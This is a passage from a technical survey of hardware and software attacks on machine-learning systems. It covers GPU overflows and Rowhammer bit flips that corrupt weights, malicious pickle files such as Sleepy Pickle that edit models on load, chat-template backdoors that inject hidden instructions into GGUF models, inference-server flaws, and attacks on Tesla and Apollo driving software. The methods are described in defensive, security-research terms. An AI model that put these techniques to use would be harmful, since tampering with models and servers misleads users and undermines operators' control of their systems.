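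### Overflows on the graphics card

Programmers write much of the software for NVIDIA's graphics cards in CUDA, an extension of C and C++, so it can contain the same buffer overflows as C and C++ programs. According to Guo and colleagues, *Mind Control Attack* (Park and colleagues, 2021) described the first attack on deep learning frameworks through graphics memory. Park's team found that programs on two older NVIDIA cards could overwrite code in that memory. Their attack reduced predictions in TensorFlow, Caffe and Microsoft's CNTK to random guesses.

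Guo and colleagues studied newer cards and used a stack overflow. The stack holds a running function's temporary data and, on these cards, its return address, which is the location of the next instruction to run when the function finishes. Their vulnerable function multiplied a table of numbers by a list. Many threads ran in parallel, and each copied its share of the list into a space for 64 numbers without checking that it would fit. The length of each share depended on the size of the user's picture, so an oversized picture could overwrite the return address and make the card run instructions hidden in the picture's data, which changed the weights.

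Ordinary processors and their operating systems have long had defences against this, but the graphics cards lacked several of them:

- The cards ran instructions from memory meant for data, and let programs overwrite code.
- They did not put a secret value next to the return address, which would reveal an overflow if it changed.
- NVIDIA's driver library always loaded at the same address, even with address randomisation switched on. On the virtual graphics cards that cloud services often use, randomisation had no effect at all.

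The fixed library made a second attack possible. The researchers reused a fragment of the library's code instead of supplying their own instructions, a technique called return-oriented programming. The fragment let them choose which weights to overwrite, but not the new values.

The table gives each model's accuracy after the two attacks, which changed weights only in the first layer.

| Model | Untouched | 10% of weights, chosen values | 10%, unchosen values | 100%, unchosen values |
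|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (10 classes) | 87.4% | 10.0% | 87.1% | 10.8% |
| VGG-19 (10 classes) | 83.6% | 13.5% | 74.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 (1,000 classes) | 85.0% | 58.2% | 84.9% | 65.3% |
| Vision Transformer (1,000 classes) | 93.6% | 0.09% | 92.8% | 88.5% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time with ten classes and 0.1% with 1,000. The researchers chose large values because most trained weights are small. The library fragment happened to write small values, close to the originals. The paper says this left accuracy largely unaffected, but both ten-class models fell to about the level of guessing once the whole first layer had changed.

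Guo and colleagues planted the overflow themselves and did not aim to find one in a real framework. They cite a study that found 13 overflows in 175 common graphics-card programs, so such bugs do occur. The experiment shows how much damage an overflow in a framework could do, but not that any current framework has one. To exploit one this way, an attacker must also know where the service keeps its weights. Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert (2025), in *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda*, still found an urgent need for better memory protection on graphics cards a year later.

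### Rowhammer

Rowhammer changes memory without any bug in the victim's software. A memory chip stores each bit as electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Each time a program opens a row to read it, cells in the neighbouring rows lose a little charge. The chip restores every row's charge at least once every 32 milliseconds, which is normally soon enough to prevent errors. But if a program opens the same rows many thousands of times in that period, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to flip its bit. The program never writes to the neighbouring row, so restrictions on where each program may write do not stop the attack.

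Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed in *GPUHammer* that repeatedly opening rows of memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows on a separate graphics card, the NVIDIA A6000. This workstation card has 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory. The memory has a defence that tracks up to 16 frequently opened rows in each bank, a section of the chip, and refreshes their neighbours early. The researchers overwhelmed it by opening more than 16 rows in rotation. They had to open a row at least 12,300 times between refreshes to flip a neighbouring bit.

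A search of four memory banks, lasting 30 hours per bank, found eight cells that flipped. The same search found none on two other NVIDIA cards, an A100 and an RTX 3080.

The attacker first finds a weak cell in his own share of the memory, then frees the piece containing it just before the victim's program requests memory. The memory manager in the test immediately reused freed memory, so the victim's weights ended up on the weak cell, next to rows the attacker still controlled.

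The attack works only if the attacker and the victim share one graphics card, taking turns of perhaps a quarter of a second. Some cloud systems allow this. Error-correcting memory must also be off, as it is by default on these cards.

### Accuracy before and after one flip

Lin and colleagues tested five image classifiers with 16-bit weights on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures in 1,000 classes.

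| Model | Before | Highest exponent bit flipped | Fraction bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

Each result after a flip is the worst of 50 attempts, and all 50 together took about half an hour per model. In every attempt, the researchers moved the weights by a random distance in memory so that the weak cell would hold a bit of a different weight. An attacker would rarely need all 50, because eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average.

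The position of the weak cell mattered much more than the choice of weight. The researchers tried four cells that changed from 0 to 1. Two of them lined up with the highest exponent bit and ruined every model, while the other two lined up with fraction bits and had almost no effect. None lined up with the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so the changes did little damage to models in that format.

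### The attacks of 2026

*GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) notes that the 2025 attack produced only eight bit flips and only degraded a model. Four attacks from 2026 went further. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of flips on the A6000 when error correction is off.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
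| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

GPUThor produced more bit flips because it opened the rows beside its target much more often than the decoy rows that distract the chip's defence. This had been difficult because graphics cards normally merge repeated reads of the same data. GPUThor avoided that by spreading the reads over different groups of threads and different parts of each row.

The 2026 attacks also targeted page tables, which record which parts of memory a program may use and are more useful to an attacker than the weights. Infosecurity Magazine's *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full System Compromise* describes how GPUBreach flipped bits in the graphics card's page tables, which let it read and write anywhere in graphics memory. From there, the researchers obtained root access to the computer itself.

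GPUThor worked on only four workstation cards from one NVIDIA generation, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. It caused no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards the researchers tried, or on cards with HBM, the stacked memory in server cards such as the A100 and H100.

### Steering one answer

Flipping a single bit is enough to ruin a model, and that bit can be in any of many weights. To make the model give a chosen answer to a chosen input while everything else still works, an attacker must flip particular bits in particular weights. Neither Guo's accuracy tests nor the GPUHammer tests included this kind of targeted attack.

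*PrisonBreak*, which *TFL* (2026) cites, needed up to 25 chosen bit flips to make language models ignore their safety restrictions, which is still a broad change in behaviour. *TFL* and *Invisible Hands* (2025) both propose ways to steer a language model by flipping bits, and the *Invisible Hands* attack does not require knowledge of the weights.

Each additional flip is hard to get because the weak cells are in fixed places. In the GPUHammer test, the attacker could move the weights only in steps of 256 bytes (2,048 bits), so each weak cell could line up with only one in every 2,048 bits of the weights. At GPUThor's rate, an A6000 would have about 5.5 million weak cells, or one in every 75,000 bits of memory. If they were evenly spread, about 2,700 of them could line up with any one chosen bit.

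An attack that needs two chosen bits is much harder. If the model occupies one continuous block, each of those 2,700 placements has a 1 in 75,000 chance of also putting the second bit on a weak cell. The chance that at least one placement puts both bits on weak cells is about 4%, and for three bits it is about one in two million. This simple estimate ignores the direction of the flips and the need to control the neighbouring rows, both of which make the attack harder. An attacker who can place each layer separately, or choose among several sets of bits, has better odds.

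An attacker who can write anywhere in graphics memory avoids this problem. Guo's injected instructions could set any weight to any value, and so could a program that controls the page tables. The attacker would still have to work out which values produce the answer he wants, but if the model is openly published, he could do that in advance on his own copy. Page-table attacks therefore make steering the model's answers more practical than more random flips would.

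### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory, or ECC, stores extra check bits with the data, about one byte for every 16 on these cards. Any two valid combinations of data and check bits differ in at least four places. If one bit flips, the original is still the nearest valid combination, so the card restores it. If two bits flip, another valid combination may be just as near, so the card can only report an error. Three flips can leave the data one flip away from a different valid combination, and the card then changes the data to match that combination instead of the original.

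NVIDIA recommended error-correcting codes (ECC) as the main defence against GPUHammer. ECC would have stopped the attack, whose eight bit flips were all in different rows. It takes up about 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes of memory, and it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in Lin and colleagues' 2025 tests.

GPUThor showed that ECC was an incomplete defence. On an A6000 with ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stopped every program on the card until it was reset. They estimate that this could cause about 5.5 hours of downtime a day for a cloud service.

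They also gained root access with ECC on, after about four days of preparation. The card takes around 10 milliseconds to stop programs after a double error, and the final steps of the attack take less than one millisecond. That version works only when the computer runs without its IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. A version that used a silent triple error worked with the IOMMU on.

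ECC is still a serious obstacle to changing weights directly. Tests on that card produced 94 double errors and only one silent triple error, and a silent error would also have to hit the right weight. But ECC does not stop an overflow, because the card calculates new check bits for whatever value a program writes.

OSG (2026), a network of research computing centres, summarises NVIDIA's August guidance, which recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU, monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares each card. Monitoring can miss an attack because the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reported in September that there was no patch and that the researchers planned to release their code on 15 November. According to OSG, a driver update can't fully solve the problem because the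 flaw is in the hardware.

### Checking the weights

A service can also calculate a checksum of the weights when it loads them, then repeat the calculation on the copy in graphics memory. This detects a changed weight whether the cause was an overflow or Rowhammer, and the service can recover by reloading the file. *LM-Fix* (2025) proposes a lightweight system for detecting bit flips in language models and recovering from them quickly.

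The main choice is how often to check the weights. Assuming a card reads 800 gigabytes a second, it would need about 20 milliseconds to read 16 gigabytes of weights. That delay is negligible if the check runs once a minute, but an attacker could then alter answers for up to a minute. Checking before every picture would remove most of that window, but might take longer than classifying the picture.

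Simpler checks can detect a ruined model. A service could reject any weight far outside the normal range, such as 32,768, or regularly test the model on a few pictures with known answers. A steered model could pass both checks, much as the compilation backdoor passed accuracy tests, but a checksum would still detect the changed weights.

The checking program needs protection too, as it does with signed settings files on a camera. Keeping it and the reference value out of graphics memory helps until the attacker gains root access to the computer.

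### Keeping customers on separate cards

Giving each customer a whole card prevents one customer from hammering another's weights. A cheaper option, available on some NVIDIA cards, is to divide the memory so that customers never share a bank. Lin and colleagues conclude that either arrangement blocks their 2025 attack on another customer's model.

Giving each customer a separate card doesn't help if the malicious program belongs to the same customer, for example because an employee installed it along with other software. GPUThor's root attack needed only an ordinary program on a computer with one user. Separate cards also don't stop the overflow that Guo and colleagues demonstrated, because the attacker ran no program on the card and only sent the service a picture. The remedy is for the service to check the size of every input before copying it, and for NVIDIA to stop programs from overwriting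 code or running data as instructions. The researchers' tests showed that a setting already in the card's page tables could make code read-only, but the driver did not use it.

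## Model files and inference servers that run an attacker's code

A malicious model file can change a model much more easily than flipping bits in graphics memory, which requires weak memory cells in the right places. Some file formats contain instructions that the computer runs while loading the model, and these can rewrite the weights before the first request arrives. Even if the model file is harmless, the program that runs the model may have flaws that let a stranger take over the server.

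### Why a pickle file can run code

Few developers train large models themselves, and many download one from a site such as Hugging Face, often as a pickle file. Pickle is Python's built-in method for saving an object, such as a trained model, so that another program can rebuild it.

Rebuilding an object can take several steps, such as creating an empty table, filling it with weights and attaching it to the right layer. A pickle file therefore stores a short program, which Python runs when it loads the file. One instruction imports a function by name, and another calls it with values stored in the file. A normal model file calls functions that build tables of weights, but Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* that a file can call almost any Python function, including one that passes commands to the operating system. The attacker doesn't need a memory bug, because the format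 allows this by design.

Security researchers have warned about the risks of pickle files since 2011. According to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025), PyTorch still made pickle its official format in 2018 because it is compact and can save complex models. Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle files. Those that offered models only in pickle format were downloaded more than 400 million times a month.

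### Sleepy Pickle

Most known malicious pickle files attack the computer that opens them. *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates an attack on the model instead, called Sleepy Pickle. The attacker adds a function to a pickle file and gets the file to the victim, for example by tampering with a download. When the victim's program loads the file, the function runs and alters the model in the computer's memory. The weights stored in the file are unchanged, so comparing them with a clean copy shows no difference. A hash of the whole file would reveal the addition, but only to someone who knew the original's hash.

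The function can change the weights, or it can replace the code that passes data into and out of the model. Trail of Bits demonstrated both:

- A change to a few weights made GPT-2-XL, an older language model, give the false advice that drinking bleach cures the flu.
- Replaced code recorded users' private data and returned it to anyone who included a secret word in their input.
- Replaced code added malicious links to a model's summaries.

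The demonstration therefore included altered answers, but Trail of Bits gives no figures for how often GPT-2-XL repeated the false advice or how much its other answers changed.

The medical attack used a modified version of Rank-One Model Editing, a method for changing a single fact in a language model. A layer multiplies a table of weights, W, by its input, x. The edit adds the product of two lists of numbers, u and v, to the table:

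W′ = W + u vᵀ

The layer's output then becomes

W′x = Wx + u (v · x)

v · x is large when the input resembles v and close to zero when the two are unrelated. The attacker chooses v to match the subject of the false claim and u to push the answer towards that claim, so the edit has little effect on answers about most other subjects. The edit also takes up little space, because u and v together have only 8,000 numbers, compared with 10.24 million in a 6,400 × 1,600 table of weights. Trail of Bits reports that such an attack can add less than 0.1% to the size of the file.

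The added function can also check where it is running. In the medical attack, it used the computer's time zone to determine whether to change the weights, so a tester in another country might see only the normal model.

Trail of Bits argues that attacking the model is more reliable than attacking the computer, because the attacker doesn't know in advance what defences the computer has. A careful operator runs the model in a sandbox, which restricts the program's access to files and networks. This protects the rest of the computer but not the model, which is inside the sandbox with the malicious function. Any pickle file that the same program opens could attack the model this way, even if the file isn't a model itself. In a variant called Sticky Pickle, Trail of Bits made the function copy itself into later versions of the model.

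### Formats that hold only data

The safest approach is to store only the weights in the model file and get the code that uses them from elsewhere. Hugging Face released a format for this, SafeTensors, in 2022. Other formats also store a description of the model's structure, which is more convenient but gives the loading program more to interpret.

| Format | What the file holds | Can loading it run an attacker's code? |
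|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Instructions that rebuild the model | Yes, by design |
| Pickle with PyTorch's restricted loader | Instructions, limited to an approved list | Not by design, but the loader has had flaws |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and a graph of operations | Yes, by design |
| Keras in "safe mode" | Weights and a description in JSON, a text format | Not by design, but the loader has had flaws |
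| ONNX | Weights and a graph of predefined operations | Possible misuse in some settings, but no known real attacks |
| SafeTensors | Weights | Independent audits judged it secure |
| GGUF | Weights, settings and a chat template | Depends on how the server handles the template |

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, tested formats and settings that their developers presented as secure. They found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run code. Two of the flaws led to the first CVE numbers for Keras's safe mode. JSON cannot run code, but a loader that rebuilds a whole model has to turn names in the JSON into Python objects, and a mistake in that step can let an attacker run arbitrary code, as pickle does. The researchers conclude that the file format alone can't guarantee safety. Their survey of practitioners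 found that labels such as "safe mode" led people to trust these settings.

Files in GGUF, a format widely used for language models, can contain text that behaves like code. This text, called a chat template, specifies how to arrange a user's messages before the model receives them, and it can include conditions and calculations that the server evaluates. The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that the model server SGLang processed these templates without a sandbox, so a malicious one could run Python code when a certain type of request arrived. Two other programs, llama_cpp_python and vLLM, had already fixed similar flaws. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists SGLang versions before 0.5.11 as affected.

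A sandbox would stop the template from running commands, but the template could still change the model's input, for example by adding a hidden instruction whenever a message contains a certain word. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) points out that anyone can change the template with an ordinary file editor, without access to the model's training or the server. Checking the weights would not reveal the edit, because it doesn't alter them.

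### What scanners miss

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malicious code. Many scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them and compare the functions the file calls with a list of dangerous ones. This works only if the scanner finds every pickle in the file and the list is complete.

In 2025, Liu and colleagues identified 22 ways in which five common libraries can open pickle data, for instance inside a compressed archive, and existing scanners missed 19 of them. They also found 133 functions in Python libraries that an attacker could misuse, and the best scanner missed 89% of these. In December, JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) reported three more flaws in PickleScan, a widely used scanner. One let a malicious file through because its extension was misleading, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains*.

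In July 2026, *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun) tested five tools on 3,000 malicious files and 3,000 popular models reasonably believed to be harmless.

| Tool | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer, which runs the file and watches it | 2,681 | 0 |
| Fickling | 3,000 | 2,834 |

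Fickling flagged every malicious file, but it also flagged 94% of the harmless ones, so its warnings are of little use. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, only about one warning in 945 would be correct.

The two zeros look worse than they are. The 3,000 malicious files used only three techniques, 1,000 files for each, so they are not 3,000 independent tests. Hugging Face's own version of PickleScan, which also has a list of approved functions, flagged the files that used two of these techniques. The attacks also require the victim to install a package or download another file along with the model. The technique that got past the restricted loader in 961 of 1,000 cases needs a malicious package that tampers with a component the loader trusts. An attacker who can persuade someone to install that package can already run code on their computer, and may not need the model file. Still, many genuine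 models come with a list of packages to install, so being asked to install one would not look unusual.

The restricted loader is a better defence than a list of dangerous functions because it rejects everything it doesn't recognise, but this means it also rejects some legitimate models. In a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, Kellas and colleagues found that 219 contained a model the loader would not load. Some libraries switch the restriction off for this reason. The loader has also had bugs. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), a crafted file could corrupt memory even with the restriction on, until PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the flaw.

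Kellas and colleagues propose analysing each library's source code to produce a separate list of approved functions for it. In their tests, this blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. Users would still be tempted to turn the protection off to load the remaining fifth.

### The Triton chain

An inference server keeps one or more models loaded, receives requests over a network, runs the models and returns the answers. NVIDIA's Triton is a popular one that can run models from many frameworks. It has a separate component, called a backend, for each type of model.

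Triton's Python backend consists of two programs, one that handles requests and one that runs the model. They exchange data through a shared region of memory, which is faster than sending messages. Any program that knows the region's name can try to open it, so the name has to stay secret. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how an attacker without a password could learn the name and use it.

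1. The attacker sends a very large request. It exceeds the memory limit, and the error message includes the full name of the backend's internal region. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025) covers this leak.
2. Triton lets users register their own shared memory so that large inputs and outputs don't have to travel over the network. The attacker registers the internal region by its leaked name. Triton did not check whether the region belonged to a user, so it accepted the name.
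3. The attacker sends ordinary requests that use the region for input and output. These let him read and write the backend's private memory, including the data that controls how its two programs communicate.

The attacker could then corrupt that data to make the server read or write outside the region, or could send false internal messages. OSV's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) describes an out-of-bounds write, and AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists CVE-2025-23334 as an out-of-bounds read. Wiz says the chain could lead to a full takeover but did not publish the last step. As in the vLLM video attack, an overly detailed error message revealed information the attacker needed.

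Wiz lists altered model answers as a possible consequence, alongside theft of models and data and attacks on the rest of the network, but it did not demonstrate altering an answer. The official description in OSV mentions "data tampering" but does not specify which data. Altered answers are plausible because the attacker could write to memory that the backend used for handling requests. To change a chosen answer, the attacker would also have to find it in that memory and overwrite it before Triton sent it, which Wiz does not report trying.

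Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA published the fix, version 25.07, on 4 August. In September, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) listed another flaw that let an attacker find the Python backend's shared region and corrupt memory, though this time the stated result was a crash.

### One flaw in several servers

Large models often run on several processors or computers at once, so the parts of an inference server have to exchange messages. Many servers use ZeroMQ, a messaging library, for this. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and immediately opens it as a pickle. Anyone who can reach a connection that uses this function can send a message that runs code on the server.

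Oligo Security found this pattern, which it called ShadowMQ, in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and in five other projects over the following year.

| Server | CVE number | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer, safe engine the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added message authentication |
| Modular Max | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with a data-only format |
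| SGLang | None at the time | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | Not fixed |

Oligo traced the flaw's spread to copied code. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's server contained code from both projects. The evidence of copying is weaker for Meta and NVIDIA, whose developers could have chosen the same convenient function independently. Either way, a fix in one project did not reach the others.

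The company demonstrated remote code execution on TensorRT-LLM and Modular Max. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. Many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so the total does not show how many AI servers are vulnerable.

SGLang continued to have the same problem in 2026. In March, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described unsafe pickle messages in SGLang's module for generating images and other media. Version 0.5.10 fixed this flaw. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another pickle flaw in an optional backup feature. No patch was available on 16 July. The developers had started replacing pickle throughout SGLang, but a setting that allowed it was still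 on by default.

### What intruders have done

Confirmed attacks on AI servers have mostly exploited the computers themselves. Oligo mentions the ShadowRay campaign, in which intruders used graphics cards to mine cryptocurrency. In the Langflow and decoy-server attacks described earlier, intruders flooded other networks with traffic, stole credentials or mined cryptocurrency.

Kellas and colleagues report that malicious model files found on Hugging Face collected details about the computer, stole credentials or opened a remote command line for the attacker. 8kSec describes a group of malicious files from early 2025 that used an unusual compression method to get past scanners. The security company ReversingLabs named the group nullifAI. A malicious file on a public site doesn't prove that an intrusion occurred, because someone has to load the file first, and some of these files may be researchers'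 tests.

None of these accounts describes an intruder who changed a model's answers. In detected cases, attackers more often wanted computing power, credentials or further access. There is also an economic reason to expect this. Mining earns money on any server with a graphics card, so criminals can automate the attack and repeat it on thousands of machines. Changing an answer makes money only if the attacker knows what the server is used to decide and can profit from a particular decision.

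The detected cases probably understate how often intruders alter an AI system's decisions. Cryptocurrency mining raises electricity use and slows the server, and flooding another network draws complaints from its owner, but a false answer has no such side effects. Public reports of altered decisions are much rarer than reports of theft and mining, but the evidence doesn't support any estimate of how often they occur.

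### Passwords, networks and signatures

Requiring a password or key would have kept anonymous attackers away from Triton, but not a customer with a valid key. As with vLLM, the server also has to check the key before it processes the request. NVIDIA's fix for TensorRT-LLM protects internal messages with the kind of message authentication code described earlier for sensors. This stops attackers who don't have the key, but anyone who steals it from one computer can still send a pickle that runs code on the others. Replacing pickle with a data-only format, as Meta and Modular did, prevents this.

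Network isolation is the simplest protection against ShadowMQ. Messages between parts of a server rarely need to cross the public internet, and CERT/CC recommends keeping these connections off untrusted networks. Isolation helps less against the Triton chain, because that attack used the same interface as ordinary requests. An operator could put a proxy in front of Triton that forwards prediction requests and blocks attempts to register shared memory.

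Isolation also doesn't fully protect against Sleepy Pickle. Suppose a company opens every downloaded pickle on a separate computer with no network access and saves the weights in SafeTensors format. The conversion would discard any replaced code. But if the malicious function had already changed the weights, the company would save the changed weights in a safe format and then trust them.

A publisher can also sign a model file. This would stop an attacker who tampers with a download, provided the loading program checks the signature before opening the file. The signature has to cover the weights, the chat template, the settings and any code that comes with them. A valid signature doesn't prove that the publisher was honest, or that the publisher's computer was free of malware when it made the file. It also doesn't stop another, unsigned pickle from altering the model after it has loaded.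 Signing therefore works best with a data-only format and a short list of trusted publishers.

### Comparing live answers with a trusted copy

The checksum described in the previous section would fail against Sleepy Pickle, because the malicious function could change the weights before the service calculates the checksum at load time. Every later check would then accept the altered weights. The reference checksum has to come from a trusted copy on another computer. Even then, a checksum of the weights would miss replaced code or an altered template.

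The operator can check for all of these attacks by comparing live answers with those of a second copy, as suggested earlier for compiled models. The second copy must be clean, and it must be loaded separately, using a data-only file. Language models are harder to compare than image classifiers because they usually choose words partly at random, so two clean copies can give different answers. The operator can instead use the clean copy to calculate how likely it was to produce each word of the live answer. A malicious link added to a summary would probably stand out as a series of very unlikely words.

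To limit the extra computation, an operator might check only a random 1% of requests. On average, about 100 altered answers would then reach users before one was checked. That may be acceptable for web summaries but not for decisions about loans or medical scans.

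## From a compromised computer to a vehicle's or robot's movements

An intruder on an inference server can change a model's answer, but in a car or robot, several more programs process that answer before anything moves. These programs are part of *D* in the first section's formula, which stands for the code that acts on the model's output. An attacker who controls one of them can turn the wheels without altering the picture or the model.

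### From a detection to a steering command

Suppose a self-driving car's object detector reports a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. Tracking software links the detections from successive frames to estimate the pedestrian's speed and direction. Planning software then decides what the car should do. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes three layers of planning. Route planning chooses the roads, behavioural planning chooses a manoeuvre such as stopping or changing lanes, and local planning works out the exact path.

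Control software converts the path into steering angles and braking commands. It sends these as short messages to the small computers that operate the steering and brakes, usually over a CAN bus, a shared line that connects the car's computers. A planner can choose the wrong manoeuvre even when it has a perfect description of the road, and a good plan doesn't help if someone replaces the steering message.

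### Replacing a Tesla's steering commands

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes tests on a Model S with software from 2018. The lab had found a way to get root access to the car's Autopilot computer remotely.

On that computer, a vision program processed the camera images, and a transmitting program turned its decisions into steering messages. A separate gateway chip forwarded these to the CAN bus that served the power steering. Each message carried a counter, a timestamp and a checksum, and there was a redundant CAN connection.

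These safeguards prevented the researchers from sending their own steering messages to the gateway. Instead, they changed the transmitting program while it was running so that it replaced the steering angle just before finishing each message. The message kept its genuine counter and timestamp, and the checksum could be recalculated for any angle. The gateway therefore received a correctly formed message from the expected computer and passed it on.

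A message authentication code would not have helped if the same program had calculated it, as with the compromised lidar and robot software described earlier. The gateway would have had to check whether the steering angle itself was reasonable.

The researchers demonstrated the attack by steering the car with a wireless gamepad. How much control they had depended on the driving mode.

| Driving mode | Control of the steering |
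|---|---|
| Parked | Unlimited |
| Just shifted from reverse to drive | Up to about 8 km/h |
| Adaptive cruise control, at high speed | Unlimited |
| Adaptive cruise control off | Possible, but reliability unclear |

In the second case, the Autopilot computer seemed to treat the car as parking itself. The lab doesn't identify the component that enforced the 8 km/h limit. It also gives no speeds, steering angles or number of attempts for the high-speed result.

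### A television and three stickers

The lab's other two attacks on the same car used adversarial examples and did not require root access to the victim's vehicle. But the researchers had used root access to their own car to study the models and test altered pictures.

The first attack switched on the windscreen wipers. Tesla used a camera and a model to estimate how likely the windscreen was to be wet, from 0 to 1. The researchers raised this score from 0.01 to 0.82 by digitally altering a picture. They then displayed a calculated pattern on a television in front of the car, and the wipers started even though the windscreen was dry.

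The second attack affected the steering. The researchers put three small stickers on the road at a junction. With Autosteer on, the car treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane line and drove into the oncoming lane. Hiding a real lane line was much harder, and worked only with patches that a driver would probably notice.

The gamepad gave an attacker much more control than the stickers, although MIT Technology Review called the sticker attack Keen Lab's most dramatic feat. The gamepad let the researchers choose the steering angle continuously, while the stickers caused one wrong manoeuvre at one prepared junction. The remedies also differ. For the sticker attack, Keen Lab suggests that the car should have recognised that the false line led into oncoming traffic and ignored it. The planning software could make that check even if the vision model still mistook stickers for lines.

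### Tesla's response

Tesla told Tencent Keen Security Lab that it had fixed the main vulnerability behind the gamepad attack in 2017 and released another security update in 2018, both before the lab reported this research. The company also said it had never seen a customer affected. But the lab got root access to version 2018.6.1 through a flaw that Tesla fixed in version 2018.24, so the 2017 update had not fixed every flaw that allowed root access.

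These updates made it harder to enter the Autopilot computer. Neither Tesla nor the lab describes a change to the steering messages, so another route to root access might have allowed the same attack. After an earlier Keen Lab attack in 2016, Tesla responded within ten days with an update and added code signing, according to *Free Fall Hacking Tesla From Wireless To CAN Bus* (2017). Code signing alone would not have detected the gamepad attack, which changed a program that was already running.

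Tesla dismissed the wiper and lane attacks as unrealistic. It pointed out that the automatic wiper setting was still in beta and that drivers could use the manual setting. It responded to the lane sticker attack by arguing that a driver can easily override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes. Business Insider reported that Tesla praised the work but said the findings did not qualify for its bug bounty. The Register (2019) could not establish whether Tesla had fully fixed the two vision flaws.

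### Cardboard boxes beside an empty lane

An attacker can also exploit planning software without breaking into the car. Wan and colleagues built PlanFuzz, a fuzzer that searches for harmless objects that make a car stop or abandon a manoeuvre. They tested the open-source planners in versions 3.0 and 5.0 of Baidu's Apollo and in one version of Autoware. They found nine flaws, seven in both versions of Apollo and two in Autoware. Seven of the nine could leave the car stopped permanently, one could keep it from changing lanes, and one could cause an emergency stop.

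One flaw came from a safety margin. Apollo 5.0 kept 0.4 metres clear of any stationary obstacle, even one outside the lane. On a narrow urban lane 2.7 metres wide, a box just outside each edge therefore reduced the usable width to

2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres

Apollo treated the car as 2.11 metres wide, so it classified the empty lane as blocked. Autoware used a margin of 1.2 metres, so boxes could stop the car from even farther away.

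Other flaws came from wrong guesses about what road users intended to do. At a junction with stop signs, Apollo waited for vehicles and bicycles that had arrived first. It also waited for bicycles parked beside the road, which never left, so the car never moved. A car following close behind could prevent a lane change, because Apollo treated that car as occupying the empty adjacent lane.

To find such flaws, a fuzzer needs criteria for when stopping is wrong. Wan and colleagues wrote rules based on normal driving, for example that a stationary object completely off the road should not stop a car from following its lane. PlanFuzz moved objects within these rules and measured how close the planner's calculations came to a decision to stop. It found each flaw in 46 seconds on average. An ordinary fuzzer, which altered the planner's input without these rules, found none of the nine in 24 hours.

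The researchers reproduced three of the attacks in a simulator with the complete driving software. They also placed a cardboard box and a bin beside a marked lane in a car park, manually drove a car past them and gave the recorded sensor data to Autoware. Its planner decided to stop in every frame. This is good evidence that the flaw can be triggered with real sensor data, but the test did not make a self-driving car stop. The results also do not show whether commercial robotaxis have the same flaws.

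Only one of the nine flaws looked like an ordinary programming mistake. The other eight came from overcautious settings or rules, which are harder to fix because a smaller safety margin around obstacles may cause collisions. Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting the margin to the car's speed, so that the car could pass obstacles slowly instead of stopping.

### Planning errors without an attacker

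Planning software can also fail in ordinary traffic. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) identifies planning as the most complicated part of both Apollo and Autoware, with about 50 sub-modules in each. In *SafePlanner* (2026), Kim, Han and colleagues ran 20,635 simulated tests of Apollo 7.0 and found 520 cases of hazardous behaviour, which they traced to 15 causes. They patched four of these causes, and the problems disappeared.

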